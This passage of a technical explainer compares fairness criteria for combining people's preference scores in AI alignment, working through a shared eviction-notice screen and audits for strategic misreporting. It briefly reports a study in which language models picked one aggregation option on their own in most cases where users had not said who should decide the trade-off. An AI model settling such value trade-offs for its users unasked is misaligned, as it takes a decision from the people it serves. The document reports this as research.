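With legal labels as the reference, the outcome is the same as under equal budgets. With medical labels, L envies M, and the outcome is the same as under max-min on honest satisfaction scores, because L and M both value a medical label at 1 and measuring in medical labels therefore compares their scores directly. The developer's choice of reference thus determines how L is compared with M. A reference proportional to what is available, as in the first row, is a natural choice but not the only defensible one.

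The example also shows how the rule breaks independence. Suppose the reference is all 200 labels and L stops valuing medical labels. L wasn't getting any medical labels, and its ranking of the divisions in the table hasn't changed. But the reference bundle is now worth only 300 to L, so L's 80 legal labels count as a larger share of it, and the rule reduces them to about 67. L could reasonably object to losing 13 legal labels because it values medical labels less.

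Complaints of this kind are hard to avoid. In *Do Irrelevant Commodities Matter?*, Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2007) prove that trying to evaluate divisions without using people's preferences over unavailable goods also leads to impossibility results, unless one restricts the preferences or divisions considered.

In return, egalitarian equivalence breaks the cycle in the example of Ines and Jonas. Let the reference bundle contain equal numbers of legal and medical questions. In division A, Ines considers her share as good as 9 of each, and Jonas considers his as good as 11 of each. After the transfer, Ines's share is equivalent to 10.5 of each and Jonas's to 8.5. Jonas is now the worse off of the two, although he still has more of both. The rule therefore ranks A above B, and it ranks C above D for the same reason. A person with more of both is certain to be better off under this rule only when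 both people hold multiples of the reference bundle.

Tungodden and Vallentyne give a reason to choose equal numbers here. They argue that when two people's preferences are mirror images, mirror-image bundles should count as equally good for them. Ines with 12 legal and 6 medical questions should therefore be as well off as Jonas with 6 legal and 12 medical, and the equal reference puts both at 10.5. A reference with three legal questions for every medical one would count Jonas as better off. But Tungodden and Vallentyne admit that few people may have preferences that mirror each other, and their condition doesn't settle the comparison for everyone else.

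### Using money as the reference

Money can serve as the reference too. *Equivalent income* (Fleurbaey, 2016) describes a measure based on the income that would leave a person as satisfied as they are now if everything except money were at a reference level, such as good health.

Suppose every user in our example has \$2,000 a month, and the reference is a chatbot that gives usable answers in the user's own language. The Tigrinya speaker would give up \$30 a month for that, so her equivalent income is \$1,970. The fussy user already has it, so his is \$2,000, however low his ratings are. The contented Tigrinya speaker, who scores her garbled answers 8, may also have an equivalent income of \$1,970, because people can be pleased with what they have and still be willing to pay for something better. But if no software has ever worked in her language, she may need to see a usable answer before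 she can say what it would be worth to her. If the developer instead chose beautifully written answers as the reference, the fussy user's equivalent income would fall as well, perhaps below hers.

Measuring in money also restores some information about how strongly people feel. The user who gets seizures might pay \$500 a month to avoid flashing pages, while the user who likes them might pay 10 cents to have them. But suppose the first user has \$5,000 a month, the second has \$2,000, and the reference is pages that don't flash. The users' equivalent incomes are then \$4,500 and \$2,000.10 if the pages flash, and \$5,000 and \$2,000 if they don't. Under max-min, the flashing pages are better because they raise the lower figure by 10 cents.

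## Choosing a criterion: one case worked through

No criterion is best for every case, so a developer has to choose one for the case at hand. It can do this in four steps:

1. Ask whether everybody has to receive the same output.
2. Find out why the low scores are low.
3. Choose what to measure and how to combine it, and record who made that choice.
4. Audit the result by halving one stakeholder's scores and checking whether the policy moves.

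Suppose a screen in a housing office's waiting room explains a new rule about evictions. A language model has written four versions of the text. Version $x$ is long and detailed, $y$ is a short list, $w$ is a list with some detail under each point, and $z$ is in Tigrinya. The screen shows one version at a time, so a policy gives each version a share of the day.

Ana values $x$ at 1 and $w$ at 0.8. Ben values $y$ at 1 and $w$ at 0.8. Cy reads only Tigrinya and values $z$ at 0.4. Each values every other item at 0.

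### Does everybody need the same screen?

If each visitor had their own screen, they could all have their favourite version. Their scores would be 1, 1 and 0.4, and nobody would envy anybody.

The office may not be able to tell Ana from Ben, but a second screen with a button for Tigrinya would let it serve Cy separately. The main screen could then always show $w$, which gives scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. None of the rules in the first table below gives any of the three a higher score, so it's worth spending some effort on this step before arguing about fairness.

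Brodkey and colleagues prove that knowing which groups people belong to doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee if membership doesn't predict what they like. But when almost all members of a group share a favourite, their method comes close to the best result for that group, given enough data. Few kinds of group membership predict preferences better than language. Whether there is enough data depends mostly on how many comparisons come from the group itself, and the amount needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Having too few Tigrinya speakers among the labelers would therefore be a bigger problem than having many languages.

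From here on, we'll assume that the office has one screen and no button.

### Why Cy reports 0.4

Cy might report 0.4 because the Tigrinya is poor, because Cy has high standards, because Cy never gives high scores to anything, or because Cy wants more screen time. Cy may also have no real opinion.

The last possibility is the easiest to test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking people the same question again later, rewording it, and changing the order of the options. Somebody whose answers change a lot may not have a preference to measure. In two datasets of ratings, leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. But the developer should check who is being left out, because garbled text could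 easily produce erratic ratings from people who badly need a better version.

If Cy's answers are consistent, the next thing to check is how Cy uses the scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models the score that person $j$ gives to response $i$ as

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, r_i + \beta_j + \text{noise},$$

where $r_i$ is a reward from a model trained on everyone's comparisons. The slope $\alpha_j$ shows how far the person spreads out their scores, and $\beta_j$ is their baseline. Most people supply few ratings, so the method moves each person's estimates towards the average, and moves them further when the person's own data are less reliable. For 1,394 raters, this reduced the typical error in predicting a score from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Demographic information was no substitute. Of six characteristics, including age and education, only gender had a clear effect, and it explained under 2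 per cent of the variation in people's baselines.

The office could ask Cy to rate other things, such as the opening hours or a bus timetable. If Cy gives 0.4 to a perfectly good timetable, the office could reasonably rescale Cy's score for $z$ to 1. But it can't check this correction against Cy's choices, because stretching a person's scale doesn't change how they rank things. In Raj's experiment, the corrected and uncorrected rewards predicted exactly the same share of choices.

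Understatement is harder to detect in one person, but the developer can look for it across many visitors by adapting the music-player experiment of Cen and colleagues. The developer would tell some visitors that the screen favours whoever is least satisfied and others that it favours the highest total, then compare the two groups' scores. If the first group gives lower scores, some of its members are probably understating.

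To find out whether Cy's low score comes from poor Tigrinya or high standards, the office can ask all three visitors what the text tells them to do if they get an eviction notice. If Cy answers as well after reading $z$ as Ana does after reading $x$, the text works and Cy just doesn't like it much. If Cy gets only 40 per cent as many answers right, the low score reflects a real problem with the text.

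### What each rule would show

Under max-min, the screen shows $w$ for a share $q$ of the day and $z$ for the rest. It doesn't use $x$ or $y$, because splitting time equally between them is worth only 0.5 to Ana and Ben, and $w$ is worth 0.8. The lowest score is highest when all three scores are equal:

$$0.8\,q = 0.4\,(1-q).$$

This gives $q = 1/3$, so Tigrinya is on the screen for two thirds of the day and everybody's score is 0.267. If Cy valued $z$ at 1, Tigrinya would be on the screen for only 0.444 of the day, and everybody's score would also be 0.444.

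If Cy values $z$ at 1 but reports 0.4, Cy's true satisfaction rises from 0.444 to 0.667, while Ana and Ben each drop from 0.444 to 0.267. But if Cy reports 0.4 because the Tigrinya is bad, a translation worth 1 to Cy would help Ana and Ben as much as Cy, raising all three scores from 0.267 to 0.444.

Maximising Nash welfare means maximising

$$(0.8\,q)^2 \times 0.4\,(1-q).$$

The answer is $q = 2/3$ whether Cy values $z$ at 0.4 or at 1, because rescaling one person's scores doesn't change it. A better translation would therefore help only Cy, whose score would rise from 0.133 to 0.333.

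The sum rule always shows $w$, which has the highest total at 1.6, and Cy gets nothing. Random dictatorship gives $x$, $y$ and $z$ a third of the day each.

The last column of the table shows the individual harm ratio, which is above 1 if somebody could more than double their satisfaction while making at most one other person worse off.

| Rule | What the screen shows | Ana | Ben | Cy | Harm ratio |
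|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $w$ always | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | infinite |
| Max-min on scores | $w$ 1/3, $z$ 2/3 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 1.75 |
| Random dictatorship | $x$, $y$ and $z$ 1/3 each | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 1.38 |
| Nash welfare | $w$ 2/3, $z$ 1/3 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.81 |
| Max-min on ability, if $z$ works fully | $w$ 0.556, $z$ 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.178 | 1.00 |
| Max-min on ability, if $z$ works 40% as well | $w$ 1/3, $z$ 2/3 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 1.75 |

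The 1.75 comes from a case where the office ignores Cy but keeps Ben at 0.267. It would then show $w$ for a third of the day and $x$ for the rest, which is worth 0.933 to Ana. Half of that, divided by the 0.267 she has, is 1.75.

The two rows for ability assume that $x$ lets Ana do everything she needs to, that $y$ does the same for Ben, and that $w$ lets each of them do 80 per cent as much. The result then depends only on what the test showed about Cy. If the text works, Cy no longer gets extra time because of a low score. If it doesn't, Cy gets as much of the day as under max-min on scores, but now for a reason the office can check. Using Nash welfare on ability instead of max-min would give $z$ a third of the day in both cases, so testing Cy would not have changed the result.

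Nash welfare is better than random dictatorship for Ana and Ben and no worse for Cy. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest another method, which maximises the sum on the condition that nobody does worse than under random dictatorship. It leads to the same policy here. A third of the day must go to $z$ to meet the condition for Cy, and the rest goes to $w$.

If the office has only pooled comparisons, it can't compute most of this table. Suppose the three visitors choose reliably and toss a coin when indifferent. Then $w$ wins 56 per cent of its comparisons, $x$ and $y$ win 50 per cent each, and $z$ wins 44 per cent. Ordinary training favours the response that wins most often, so a model trained with a weak KL penalty would nearly always show $w$, which is also the choice under the sum.

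But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that near-copies can change the outcome. Suppose the model produces two near-copies of $x$, which Ana likes slightly less than the original and the others find just as useless. Since $x$ usually beats its copies, it now wins 57 per cent of its comparisons, while $w$ wins 53 per cent. The screen would switch to $x$, although nobody's opinion of the original four versions has changed.

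The proportional policy of Kim and colleagues, which uses comparisons to approximate random dictatorship, would give $x$, $y$ and $w$ 27 per cent of the day each and $z$ 18 per cent, which is little more than half of Cy's third.

### Choosing a rule for the screen

Nash welfare is the best of these rules for this screen, combined with a better Tigrinya text if the test shows that Cy can't use the current one. Nash welfare also limits the damage if others lie. As long as nobody reports a score below zero, it gives an honest person at least a third of what their favourite is worth to them. Random dictatorship gives Ana, Ben and Cy exactly a third when everybody is honest.

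Someone who thinks Cy's understanding of eviction law matters more than Ana's and Ben's comfort could reasonably choose max-min on ability until the better text is ready. The office can't settle this disagreement using the scores, so it also has to decide who may settle it.

A developer shouldn't leave that decision to a language model by accident. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two people's ratings of five options, including 1,200 cases in which the sum and max-min favoured different options. When the request didn't say who should decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, the models simply recommended one option in 93 to 98 per cent of these cases. When the users said this decision was theirs, the models almost always laid out the possible results and asked which approach to use. When the users told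 the models to decide, the models always did, but different models favoured different rules.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that developers also report any safety limits, who set them, and whether they affect some groups more than others. For instance, if the office's lawyers forbid machine-translated legal text, $z$ is excluded before any rule is applied, so Cy gets nothing whichever rule is used.

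### Halving Ana's scores

For the audit, the developer changes one person's reported scores, computes the new policy, and values it using the original scores. Suppose Ana multiplies all her scores by $s$, where $s$ is less than 1. Max-min makes the three reported scores equal again, at some level $t$. For Ben to reach $t$, $w$ needs $1.25t$ of the day, and for Cy to reach it, $z$ needs $2.5t$. Ana needs a true satisfaction of $t/s$. She already gets $t$ from $w$, so the screen makes up the difference by showing $x$ for $t/s - t$. The shares add up to 1:

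$$1.25\,t + 2.5\,t + \frac{t}{s} - t = 1.$$

Solving for $t$ and dividing by $s$ gives Ana a true satisfaction of

$$\frac{t}{s} = \frac{1}{1+2.75\,s}.$$

This is 0.267 if she is honest, 0.421 if she halves her scores, and 0.593 at $s = 1/4$. In the last case, Ben and Cy drop to 0.148 each. As $s$ approaches zero, the screen shows $x$ almost all day.

Halving alone isn't a sufficient audit, because the sum passes it. The table shows Ana's true satisfaction after several different lies.

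| What Ana reports | Max-min | Sum | Random dictatorship | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.267 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| Every score halved | 0.421 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| Every score multiplied by 5 | 0.056 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| Every score lowered by 0.2 | 0.413 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.574 |
| $w$ at just above 0.2 | 0.389 | 0.800 | 0.333 | 0.583 |

Multiplying by 5 changes the result under the sum to $x$, which then has a total of 5, while $w$ has only 4.8. It also changes the result under the version with guaranteed minimums, but the effect is limited. Ana would get 0.583, and Ben would still have his guaranteed 0.333.

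*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) argues that a rule that makes people report truthfully should be unaffected by the scale of their reports, and recommends Nash welfare when that scale is meaningless. However, the last two rows show that a rule can ignore scale and still reward lying. If Ana claims $w$ is worth only a little more than 0.2 to her, the Nash policy shows $x$ for a quarter of the day, $w$ for about 0.417 of the day and $z$ for a third. She gains 0.05 and Ben loses 0.2.

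This lie is risky. Nothing changes if Ana reports $w$ at 0.5 or more, and if she reports it below 0.2, the compromise disappears from the screen and she gets 0.333. The same happens if Ben tells the same lie. Each version except $w$ then gets a third of the day, and both Ana and Ben are worse off than if they had been honest.

The developer should repeat the audit for every stakeholder. If Cy halves the score for $z$ under max-min, $z$ gets 80 per cent of the day instead of 67. The audit shows what people could gain by lying, but not whether anyone has lied.

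### Rescaling scores before combining them

A developer who wants to keep max-min could first put everybody's scores on a common scale, so that Ana gains nothing by halving hers. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this before averaging. It treats each stakeholder's weights as a vector and scales all the vectors to the same length, though it notes that the weights could be made to add up to 1 instead.

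But the choice of scale affects the result. If we set everybody's favourite to 1, max-min gives $z$ 44 per cent of the day. If we scale all the vectors to the same length instead, $z$ gets 38 per cent, and if we make each person's scores add up to 1, it gets 31 per cent. Cy loses time under the last two scales because $z$ is the only version Cy likes, so all of Cy's score is on $z$. Ana can also still gain by lying about $w$. When everybody's favourite is set to 1, reporting $w$ at just above 0.2 raises her true satisfaction from 0.444 to 0.583.

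### Auditing a real model

The office can recompute its policy in a second, but retraining a language model for every possible lie would be expensive. Some methods avoid this by combining the scores while the model is writing. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for max-min. The method solves a small optimisation problem to find the weights on the objectives that make the current outcome look worst, then adjusts the model's choice of words accordingly. The experiments used up to ten objectives. If each objective were one stakeholder's reward, a developer could halve that reward and generate new answers without training anything.

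When the scores are built into the model, a developer may be able to decide what to test by using influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of feedback changed a trained reward model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used them to detect biased labelers. A developer could use them to find the people whose labels affected the reward model most, and run the full audit only for those people. Influence functions can't replace the audit, because they only estimate changes in the reward model, and a small change there can have a large effect on the policy.

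The developer should also train the model twice on unchanged scores. If those two models differ from each other as much as a model trained on unchanged scores differs from one trained on halved scores, the audit has not detected an effect of halving the scores.

### Signs that a criterion is failing

A rule that passed the audit can still go wrong later, when new people arrive or people learn how it works. The signs depend on the criterion:

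- Max-min on scores is failing if screen time keeps moving towards whoever lowered their scores last. It also fails if somebody can't be helped at all. Suppose Dee reads neither English nor Tigrinya. The lowest score is then zero whatever the screen shows, so max-min can't choose between policies.
- Nash welfare has the same problem with Dee, because one zero makes the whole product zero. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives this sensitivity to a single person as a reason for starting with the sum. For the office, the better answer is to add a version that Dee can read. Another warning sign is that scores for the compromise drop soon after the office announces the rule.
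- The sum is failing if the same people get nothing every time, or if scores pile up at the top of the scale.
- Random dictatorship is failing if nearly everybody would accept a compromise that never appears, like $w$ in this case.
- Equal budgets are failing if the same number of labels makes the text much more usable in one language than in another.
- A test for envy tells the office nothing here, because any policy for a single shared screen passes.
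- A low harm ratio is misleading if somebody still has nothing. If the office had to print one version as a poster, $w$ would have a ratio of 0.63. The only poster that helps Cy is $z$, and $z$ hurts two people, so the test ignores Cy's complaint.
- A measure of ability is failing if it rises while people do no better with real eviction notices, or if the best policy changes when somebody splits one goal into several. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break their own measure. They also mention that a system could pursue some other target on the condition that people's measured power doesn't fall, which would make errors in the measure less dangerous than maximising it.
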